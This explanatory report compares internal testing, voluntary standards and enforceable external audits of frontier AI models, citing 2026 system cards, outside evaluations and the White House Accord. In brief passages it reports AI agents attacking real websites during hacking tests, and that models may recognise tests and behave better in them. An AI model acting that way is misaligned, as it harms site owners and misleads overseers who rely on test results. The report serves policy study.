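# Who should test advanced AI systems: enforceable external audits, internal testing and voluntary standards

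## Who tests AI systems, and what an audit is

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, test those models themselves before release. Their staff check whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether it does things nobody asked it to do, and whether its safeguards work. The larger developers set out in a safety framework which dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if they find one. A capability threshold is the level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. With each major model, these developers publish a system card, which reports the tests and their results. This is all internal testing, in which the developer designs the tests, runs them and judges the results.

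Outside organisations also test AI systems, mostly with the developer's permission. They include nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI models can do unaided, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and, recently, a consulting firm. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes laws on independent verification, estimated that there are only a few dozen such organisations worldwide. The dispute is about whether these outside checks should remain voluntary for developers or become a legal requirement.

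### The vocabulary

Bogen (2025) warned in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), that writers often use "auditing", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably, so the parties to an agreement may expect different things from it.

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. Bogen points out that red-teaming can have two different aims. Some red-teamers look for harms that nobody foresaw, which takes a wide mix of testers who are free to choose their own approach. Others check whether a particular safeguard holds, which is better done by a few specialists who know exactly what output they are trying to extract. If a system card mentions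 red-teaming without giving its aim, readers cannot tell which kind was done.

An audit is a check by an outside assessor of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. An evaluation can end with a score, but an audit must also judge whether the score, or the practice behind it, meets the criteria. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standards bodies' general vocabulary for checks on products and organizations, defines an audit as gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. It notes that someone has to define those requirements beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed proposal for audits in which auditors with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate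 its systems and practices against relevant standards.

A standard is a document that states requirements. Some standards specify how a product must perform. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, specifies how an organisation must run its processes, without setting a level that the product must reach. Certification is a third party's formal statement that somebody has met the requirements. ISO/IEC call it a declaration when a company makes that statement about itself, and accreditation when an authoritative body formally recognises a certifier's competence. *What is certification?* (2021), from IAF, the former international association of accreditation bodies, says people usually associate certification with two management-system standards, ISO 9001 and the environmental standard ISO 14001. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity does not by itself give a legal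 guarantee.

The same vocabulary sorts checks by who makes them. In a first-party check, the provider or a consultant it controls assesses the provider's own product. In a second-party check, the assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a customer does. ISO/IEC also put regulators who enforce consumer-protection law in this group. In a third-party check, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. Writers on AI use these terms less strictly, and generally count a government institute that tests models as a third party.

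ISO/IEC also distinguish independence from impartiality. Independence is freedom from another's control. Impartiality is objectivity, which one can read as freedom from conflicts of interest. An auditor who takes no orders from a developer is independent, but may not be impartial if they hope to win next year's contract.

### Running tests and judging evidence

Outside assessors do two different jobs that often go by the same name. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, calls them fact generation and evidence analysis in a post on the forum LessWrong. Fact generation means running a test to learn something nobody knew before. METR and the UK institute do this when they measure dangerous capabilities, and so do security specialists who try to break into a developer's network. Evidence analysis means judging whether existing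 material, much of it from the developer, supports a conclusion. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on sabotage, in which the company argued how much risk its models pose and why. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach AAL-1, the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can give.

A tester may get an exact answer to a question that turns out to matter little. A reviewer can weigh the whole argument, but depends on the developer for true and complete material. Shlegeris suspects that in the period of greatest risk, outsiders will produce only a small part of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest. He doubts that one organisation should both test and review, since the skills differ, and finds it odd that proposals such as *Frontier AI Auditing* combine the two jobs. The proposal does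 offer a reason, which is that at its higher levels the auditor is supposed to rely less and less on the company's word, and this is hard to do without running some tests.

### Five choices in any testing regime

Any arrangement for testing AI systems, whether set by company practice or by statute, settles five matters: who chooses the test, who runs it, what criterion it applies, who sees the result, and what happens if the system fails. An arrangement can be independent in one of these respects but not in another. Bogen judges an assessment's independence by whether the developer controls which systems are inspected, which questions the assessor may ask about them, and how much of the findings is disclosed.

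In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) discuss who is best placed to develop evaluations. They treat this as a separate task from conducting them, though they acknowledge that the boundary sometimes blurs. An outsider who runs the developer's own question set on the developer's own settings can confirm the score, but the developer has still chosen the questions.

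The criterion separates passing from failing. It should be set before the test, because people who set it afterwards could choose it to get the result they want. Bogen recommends that evaluators define in advance the range of acceptable results or the threshold that would pose a concern.

Results can go to the engineers, the board, a regulator or the public, usually with less detail at each step. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else. Shlegeris calls publishing a conclusion without the private facts behind it "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean the term as an insult. The practice protects trade secrets, but readers have to trust the assessor's judgement where they cannot check it.

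Failing a check may have no consequence, or it may lead to a ban on release. A check is enforceable if refusing, failing or falsifying it has a legal consequence. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can penalise a developer merely for breaking. Bogen, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

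### One claim under three regimes

A hypothetical developer states, "Our safeguards stop a novice from getting useful help with a biological weapon." Three of these words must be defined before anyone can test the claim. A "novice" might be a school-leaver or a biology graduate. Help is "useful" only compared with something else, perhaps an ordinary search engine. "Stop" could mean every time or nearly every time. Whoever chooses these definitions partly determines the result. Here is how the five choices might be made under internal testing, a voluntary certificate and a legally required audit.

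| Choice | Internal testing | Voluntary certificate | Legally required audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the test | The developer's biosecurity team | The body that owns the certification scheme | The auditor, within what the law says the developer must show |
| Who runs it | The same team, perhaps with consultants | A certifier that the developer selects and pays | An approved auditor with a legal right of access |
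| Criterion | The capability threshold in the developer's safety framework | The scheme's published requirements | A requirement in law, or in a standard that a regulator has approved |
| Who sees the result | Management in full; the public in a system card | Developer and certifier; the public sees a certificate or nothing | The regulator in full; the public with redactions |
| What follows from failure | Whatever management decides | No certificate, though the developer may release anyway | An order to fix the fault, a fine or a bar on release |

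Suppose now that the test is a trial with 200 volunteers who have no laboratory training. Half use the AI system with its safeguards on, half use only a search engine, and specialists mark their answers to harmless stand-in questions. Fifteen of the hundred with the AI system pass, against six of the others. (These figures are invented too.)

Under internal testing, the team reports the gap of nine to management. Suppose the safety framework refers to "significant" help but gives no number. Management may consider nine significant and hold the model back, or consider it small, release the model, and in good faith report "limited" help in the system card. Readers of the card cannot tell whether the team ran one trial or published the best of four. However, the team can strengthen a filter and test again the next morning, which outsiders are unlikely to match.

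A certification scheme might allow a gap of no more than five, and the developer would then fail. It can improve the safeguards and reapply, look for an easier scheme, or go without certification. If the scheme rests on a management-system standard, the certifier may never consider the gap. It checks that the developer has a documented process for testing biological risk and someone responsible for acting on the results, then issues a certificate that is accurate but has no bearing on the claim. Failure can also have legal consequences. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl describes, as a critic, Fathom's proposal for a scheme in which government licenses the verifiers. Joining would be voluntary, but only developers that joined would gain the scheme's partial protection from some forms of liability.

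If the law set the same limit of five, the auditor would have to report a failure, and the regulator could keep the model off the market until the developer closed the gap. Hiding the trial would also be an offence. But if lawmakers require an audit against the developer's own safety framework, the developer again sets the criterion, and the auditor has to judge whether nine counts as "significant". A statute also can't make a weak test good. Volunteers answering stand-in questions for an afternoon are a poor substitute for a determined attacker with months to spend. Alex Mallen, also of Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to get results that are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

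### The dispute in 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested for their hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, and the heads of leading developers then committed to third-party audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In September, California's governor signed one law on standards for verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators. The same month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators called for standards of independence in their field, and six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Congress has bills before it that would make checks compulsory. One would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. Its sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer,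 says that whether safeguards should be mandatory or voluntary is a central disagreement in AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

There are three main positions on who should test advanced AI systems. Supporters of internal testing want a model's developer to do most of the testing and bring in outsiders where they add something. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes internal teams that assess capabilities and then safeguards, with third parties complementing them "where appropriate". Supporters of voluntary standards and agreements want common rules and outside checks that developers choose to accept. A third group wants enforceable external audits. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, where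 Brundage works, supports requiring such audits of every frontier developer.

One can hold more than one of these positions. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing complements internal safety work and outside regulation and replaces neither, and a law could require an audit against a standard that began as a voluntary one. A check can also be external without being enforceable. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary, but it gave SecureBio no power to insist on more time. SecureBio narrowed its work and disclosed the shortfall. Conversely, a law that punishes false statements in system cards would put legal force behind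 a developer's account of its own tests without requiring outside testers.

The best mix of external audits, internal testing and voluntary standards depends largely on five questions. Do voluntary commitments change what developers do? How much access do outsiders need for their findings to be useful? Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it? Is there a reliable standard to test against? Do legally required audits work in the industries that already have them?

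## The case for testing by the developer

Supporters of internal testing argue that a frontier developer can do most of the testing better than anyone else. As an example of what this work involves, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released on 22 September 2026, gives the company's account of the tests it ran.

### How a developer tests a model

Testing begins with a threat model, a description of who or what could cause serious harm with a system, and how. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has one threat model for existing chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. The company calls the corresponding capability levels CB-1 and CB-2. The company also considers AI systems that could take over or greatly speed up AI research, and misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk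 Report* (2026) for August treats catastrophic harm from misalignment as more likely to come from the company's own use of its models than from customers' use.

Staff turn these threat models into evaluations, which they can run on a model during training. Developers differ in how often they promise to run them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the written commitments of twelve companies. Anthropic had set testing intervals by both time and computing power used. Naver, a South Korean company, promised a test every three months or whenever performance had grown sixfold. Seven of the twelve committed to little or no regular testing.

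A model's first answers may understate what it can do, so testers try to draw out its best performance, for instance by rewording a task or giving the model extra tools. Researchers call this elicitation. Developers can also test versions that no customer ever gets. To find out how well Opus 5.5 could plan and run a covert influence campaign in a simulation, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, which is less likely to refuse. The variant did better at this than Claude Opus 5, though not quite as well as Claude Mythos 5.1. (Mythos 5.1 is one of two forms of the same model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the other form, Claude Fable 5.1, is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.)

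Red-teaming tests the safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic says the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, and that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the most serious kind of input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It has temporarily set a wider safety margin while it works to reduce false alarms. The company also runs an internal test it calls an automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic has recently broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, but concedes that the tests still have limits.

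The next step is to compare the results with the capability thresholds. These were Anthropic's main conclusions on Opus 5.5.

| Risk | Anthropic's judgement | Evidence it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Treats the model as having this capability | Results differ only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1; the model gets the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1 |
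| New chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Not reached | Several weaknesses that ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 remain, and limit the model's ability to replace scarce experts |
| Automated AI research | Not reached | The model is far from replacing research staff; internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI |
| Cyberattacks | No sign that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities | It matches or beats Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every internal cyber evaluation in the card |
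| Misalignment | Risk of catastrophic harm is low | The argument in the August risk report |

Much of this is judgement by comparison. Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 and Opus 5.5 is much like it, so Opus 5.5 is judged not to reach CB-2 either. This is a sensible way to save work, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the later one. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepted the same reasoning when Anthropic applied it to that model in an earlier card. He was less happy with the tests of how well a model works on its own. These were "fully saturated", meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart, and he thought the company was going on "vibes".

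The threshold for AI research also leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose a team uses AI to make twelve months' progress in six, a twofold acceleration. If the company also hired more people and bought more chips that year, someone has to estimate how much of the gain came from AI. Someone also has to decide how long the gain must last to count as "sustained". The thresholds change too. Anthropic lists updated versions of both the AI research threshold and the one for new weapons among the policy changes in its August risk report. Under an earlier wording of CB-2, a model reached the threshold if it could help people make and use such weapons. Under the later wording, it must be able to stand in for one of a small number of leading specialists, which is harder, so "not reached" can mean different things in two cards from the same company.

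### From results to a release

Most frameworks are fairly clear about how a company decides what to do with test results. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies at least half marks for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model. At OpenAI, staff compile a report on capabilities and another on safeguards for a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The leaders can decide without the group, and a committee of the board can reverse their decisions. At Amazon, any result above a threshold goes to the head of the model's development team, the chief security officer and the lawyers.

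Anthropic's framework has changed since Stelling and colleagues scored most of it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi interprets the 2026 version as giving the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body outside the board) a chance to veto big advances in capability. He thinks the plan rests on trust, since the company can change it at any time.

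Important decisions about a model often come before its public release. A company's engineers may give a model access to internal systems and use it for months before any customer does. In February 2026 Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use the model, to make sure it would not damage internal infrastructure. The company had not done this with earlier models. It later restricted Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive security work because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities, though the company's framework did not require the restriction.

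A model can cross a threshold and still be released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says it is the first of the company's models to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model on 3 September. It had said before the launch that only a group of testers would at first be able to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

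A risk report is broader than a system card, which covers a single model. Anthropic said in its February 2026 report that it expected to publish one every three to six months, and that the reports would go beyond the analysis in the cards. The August report sets out the argument on misalignment as a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It then lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and so behave better in them than elsewhere. Anthropic also included its own model Claude's review of the assessment.

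### What the developer has that others lack

The developer has access to the model before anyone else. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that elicitation often takes many rounds of adjustment to a particular model, so designing a good test may need as much access as running it. A developer that finds a fault halfway through training can also change the training and test again, every day if it wants to, while an outsider who gets the finished model shortly before release can only report the fault.

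Some models are never released, so outsiders can test them only with the developer's permission. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August document, discusses one such model, which Anthropic calls Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. If the worst harm from misalignment is more likely to come from internal use, as Anthropic argues, then tests of unreleased models like this one matter more than tests of models on sale.

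Developers also know things about themselves that a test of the model cannot show. For example, judging whether AI has doubled the speed of research at Anthropic means comparing what the company's staff got done this year with what they would have done without AI. Anthropic can look at its own projects, staffing and use of computing power. An outsider would need the same records or would have to guess from the model's performance on sample tasks.

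Staff, money and secrecy are also reasons for developers to test their own systems. Thurnherr and colleagues list high expertise and low cost among the advantages of having companies develop evaluations. They suggest that when a danger is close and no adequate test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do it, which will sometimes be the developer. Companies gain most from advanced AI, so they arguably should bear most of the cost of checking it. They also have good commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model away from anyone who might reveal how it works. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons can involve information that is itself dangerous, which is another reason to limit how many people handle it.

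Some of these advantages are easier to share with outside testers than others. Thurnherr and colleagues describe how outsiders could work on the developer's servers, or through special connections that allow deeper tests than the ordinary product does, and they note that governments could require companies to give access. Exclusive access to a model is therefore partly the developer's choice, which makes it a weak reason for leaving the tests to the developer. Secrecy can also be a reason for governments to do the testing, because some tests of biological, chemical or nuclear risk need classified information, which government bodies are better placed to hold than a private company. Outsiders would find it harder to match the developer's daily presence during training.

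The strongest objection to internal testing is the conflict of interest. A company that wants to sell a model also chooses the tests, judges the results and sometimes rewrites the threshold. Thurnherr and colleagues think the danger depends on how serious the risk is and whether outsiders can verify the results, and they see a bigger role for government where private incentives are poor. One can accept all of this and still want the developer to run most of the tests, just as a teacher may set and mark most of a pupil's work while someone else marks the final examination.

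### Could anyone else have done it?

In a 2024 online discussion of Anthropic's safety framework, an employee defended the company's approach by arguing that no third party could yet carry out a real audit, so the company could not promise one. Anthropic had instead committed to asking outside experts for comments and to funding new evaluators. METR, the best-known candidate, had said that it was not auditing the developers and had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Someone from METR replied that the organisation was short of capacity, but that developers' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

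Two years later the claim is only partly true. METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, both tested Opus 5.5 before its release. METR (2026) wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing it. METR worked without pay and had access for ten business days, half the 20 that the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary. It tested the model on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR explained at the top of the published summary that it had drafted the text, that Anthropic could review and edit it, and that METR had approved the final version.

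An outside organisation can now test a frontier model before release and report on an important question, but this still falls short of an audit. METR said that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic fairly describes the external testing as "consistent with" its own conclusion on AI research, but METR did not check that conclusion against the threshold. thezvi notes that Anthropic has undertaken only to "work towards" comprehensive, public external review of its risk reports.

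The 2024 argument is therefore now weaker for testing than for auditing. If METR was right about the main obstacle, developers could do much to remove what remains of it themselves.

### Who inside the company can object

A supporter of internal testing might argue that large companies in other industries often check themselves successfully, but those companies usually separate the people doing a job from the people checking it. Managers who run an activity are responsible for its risks, and a risk officer or committee advises and challenges them. Internal auditors, who should be independent of both, check whether the whole arrangement does what the company claims. As employees, they can see almost everything, and reporting to the board gives them some protection from the managers whose work they examine.

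AI developers have promised very little internal auditing. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on it, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for stating that its framework was subject to the company's broader governance, including independent internal audit. It was unclear whether the auditors would examine AI risks and safeguards or only check that people had followed procedure. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, and Anthropic scored 25%, while Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%.

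Other internal checks were patchy. Eight of the companies had no executive risk officer in their frameworks, and none had fully established a central team to coordinate the management of AI risk. OpenAI scored well for its advisory group but less well for allowing challenges to management, because its leaders can act without the group. Anthropic stood out for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved decisions on training and release. It was not clear whether this officer was meant to make these decisions or challenge them, and one person would struggle to do both. Anthropic and G42 also promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously, which gives employees who disagree with a release a channel for raising concerns.

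These scores measure written commitments. A company may have internal auditors whom its safety framework does not mention, or may promise a function and then neglect it. Anthropic also released a new framework while Stelling and colleagues were writing, and they seem to quote mostly from the older one. Still, the gap is a particular problem for the case for internal testing, because anyone who wants developers to check themselves should especially want strong internal auditors. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had internal auditors, so developers would not have to invent the role. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers may simply not have adopted this practice, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. Some of the frameworks even promise more external than internal review. G42 committed to annual external audits, and Anthropic to an outside review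 about once a year, though only of whether it had followed its procedures.

### What outsiders learn, and when

The case for internal testing also depends on developers telling others what they find. This became a practical concern in 2026, when AI agents attacked real websites. A developer has the records of what its agents did, but a website's owner may notice an intrusion without knowing where it came from, and the public may notice nothing.

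Neither of Anthropic's main safety documents is designed to give prompt warning. Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model, so the card doesn't help with an accident involving an unreleased model. A risk report does cover unreleased models, but with a delay. The August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July, according to thezvi, who thought a one-month gap would have been fine a year earlier but now seemed long. If an agent had broken into somebody's computers on 16 July, the August report would not have covered it, and at intervals of three to six months the next report would be due between November and February. Anthropic could publish a separate notice the morning after the incident, but its reporting timetable would not require it to.

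Promises to tell the authorities leave similar gaps. Anthropic's older framework committed it to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard ones, and Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses a material risk to public safety. Both promises depend on what a model can do, so they do not cover an accident with a model below that level. xAI's framework of February 2025 committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by that August the wording had become "may notify". None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

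Developers can fairly reply that they disclosed much of what the public knows to their discredit. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, when tested as a coding and computer-use agent without its additional safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it compared, and that the model had got worse in long conversations about tracking and surveillance. OpenAI placed Astra at its highest level of cyber capability without any outsider forcing it to, and this finding brought extra restrictions on the product. The company also keeps a public list of changes to its system card. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after the launch, OpenAI (2026) noted there that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions.

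This is good evidence that developers publish unwelcome test results, but weaker evidence that they disclose accidents. A poor score goes into a card that the company was going to publish anyway, and may make the rest of the card more believable. With an accident, someone at the company has to decide to disclose it, often while the facts are still unclear and the lawyers are worried, and the published frameworks leave most of that decision to the company.

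## The case for voluntary standards and agreements

A company that tests its own systems also chooses what to promise and what to publish. Supporters of voluntary standards and agreements hope to limit those choices without waiting for a law. Companies accept common rules, and customers, rivals and reporters can then compare what a company does with what it agreed to do. These standards and agreements range from free advice to a document signed by the US president, and some require much more of companies than others.

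### Guidance and certificates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, from hospitals to frontier developers, and it divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and who is responsible for what. "Map" covers working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and how it could go wrong. "Measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to deal with first and how. NIST added a companion document for generative AI in 2024.

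NIST sets no required scores for the framework and issues no certificate, so a company can say it follows the framework after doing a great deal or very little. The framework is useful mainly as a shared checklist and as a text that others can build on.

Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and the IEC published in December 2023. An organisation first chooses what the certificate will cover, which may be the whole company or a single product line. Within that scope, it needs an AI policy, people with clear responsibilities, a method for assessing risks, and assessments of how its systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists controls on matters such as data and suppliers, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. The certifier usually reads the organisation's documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to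 check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter check each year.

Suppose a developer's procedure says that the head of biosecurity must approve every release. The certifier picks three recent releases, asks for the approvals and finds only two. It records a nonconformity, and the developer has to find out why the third is missing and stop it happening again. But if the certifier finds all three, it has no criterion for judging whether the head of biosecurity was right to give them. So the certificate covers how the organisation runs its processes within the stated scope, not what a particular model can do or how well its safeguards work.

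ISO/IEC 42001 also requires internal audits, which most developers left out of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. To get the certificate, a developer would have to plan these audits, use impartial auditors and report the results to management.

### What the industry body recommends

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on technical evaluations, best practices and standards, according to IAPP's *After White House announcement top tech companies form AI partnership*. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) listed the conditions for joining. Members had to develop and deploy frontier models, be dedicated to safety, take part in joint initiatives and share research, but they did not have to reach any particular test result.

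In an August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum identified three functions of third-party assessments. The first is confirmation, in which an outsider checks the developer's work. The assessor might rerun a test, examine whether it measures the right thing, or review the developer's reasoning from the results to the decision to release. For example, if a developer finds that its model falls just short of a threshold for autonomous AI research, an outsider could repeat the tests behind that finding. The second function is robustness, in which outsiders apply methods they choose themselves or try to defeat the safeguards. The third is supplementation, in which outsiders provide the developer with additional expertise or staff.

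Under this scheme, METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report counts as confirmation, and running its own tasks on Opus 5.5 counts as robustness. Supplementation is hardly a check on the developer, as the Forum more or less acknowledges. When a system card mentions "third-party testing", the outsiders may have challenged the company's conclusions, or they may only have filled a gap in its staff, such as a shortage of biologists.

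The Forum acknowledges limits to each kind of assessment. Repeating a test takes time and computing power, may require access to company secrets, and won't give identical results because models vary from run to run. A reviewer who works from documents learns how a developer designed its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they perform under stress. The Forum also says the lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare.

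For these reasons, the Forum presents the report as a description of practices that its members use or have considered, so a member cannot breach it. The developer decides whether and when to bring in outside assessors. The Forum thinks outside assessment is most valuable for models near or past a capability threshold. This is sensible, but developers usually rely on their own tests to judge how near a model is. If those tests understate what the model can do, the developer may see no reason to seek an outside assessment.

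### Pledges to governments

A pledge to a government adds a public event and a list of the companies taking part. Seven companies made pledges to the Biden White House in July 2023, and eight more did so in September. In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" for misuse, societal risks and national-security concerns, including biological and cyber risks. Pledges that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), allowed for companies' different roles and the capabilities of each system. Both groups intended their pledges to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

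Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the companies were expected to manage severe risks, be accountable for doing so, and be open about their approach. Each would publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies by March 2025. The commitments were weaker on outside involvement, as companies promised to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others took part in assessing the risks.

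The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, with the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is now the Trump administration's official term for AI.) President Trump signed it with the chief executives of five companies: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the sixth. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

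1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to stop models hacking into systems.
2. An internal team to make sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
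4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors, and to make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The third layer goes further than the Seoul promise because each company must bring in an outside auditor. But the words "as intended" leave the criterion largely to the company. If a developer designs a monitoring system to catch attempts to steal passwords, an auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended, even if the likelier danger is something else. Under the four layers, the auditor reports to the board committee, with no mention of a regulator or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, adds that it does not define who is qualified to assess or what independence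 requires. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She is right about this gap, although her firm sells such assessments and she has an interest in stricter rules.

The Accord itself imposes no legal penalty on a signatory that does nothing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes it as not legally enforceable, while Trump called it "morally binding". Companies could also decline to join. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had joined the 2023 pledges.

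The promises became more definite on 3 December, when officials and the signatories agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported these from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim to" have board committees meet to review compliance. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reported that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and that they stressed the need for auditing standards.

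So the auditors may start a month before the standards are in place. That could work if they spend January planning, but if they help write the controls that month, they will later be judging their own work, one of the conflicts Desai warns about.

### Why keep it voluntary?

The current US administration is the most powerful supporter of this approach. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". In June the president had also ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier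 models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

The companies that signed the Accord do not all want the same thing from it. Amodei called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Supporters of a voluntary agreement may oppose a law or see the agreement as a first step towards one.

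Supporters can first argue that voluntary agreements adapt faster than statutes. The models that defined the frontier in the 2023 pledges are now far behind it. If a legislature had written that year's tests into a statute, developers might now be running tests that every new model passes. The Accord, by contrast, includes a promise about models that hack into systems, and the companies signed it within months of such incidents. This is a good reason to keep test methods out of statutes, but a weaker reason to avoid legal duties altogether, because a legislature can require outside testing and let a regulator or standards body update the method.

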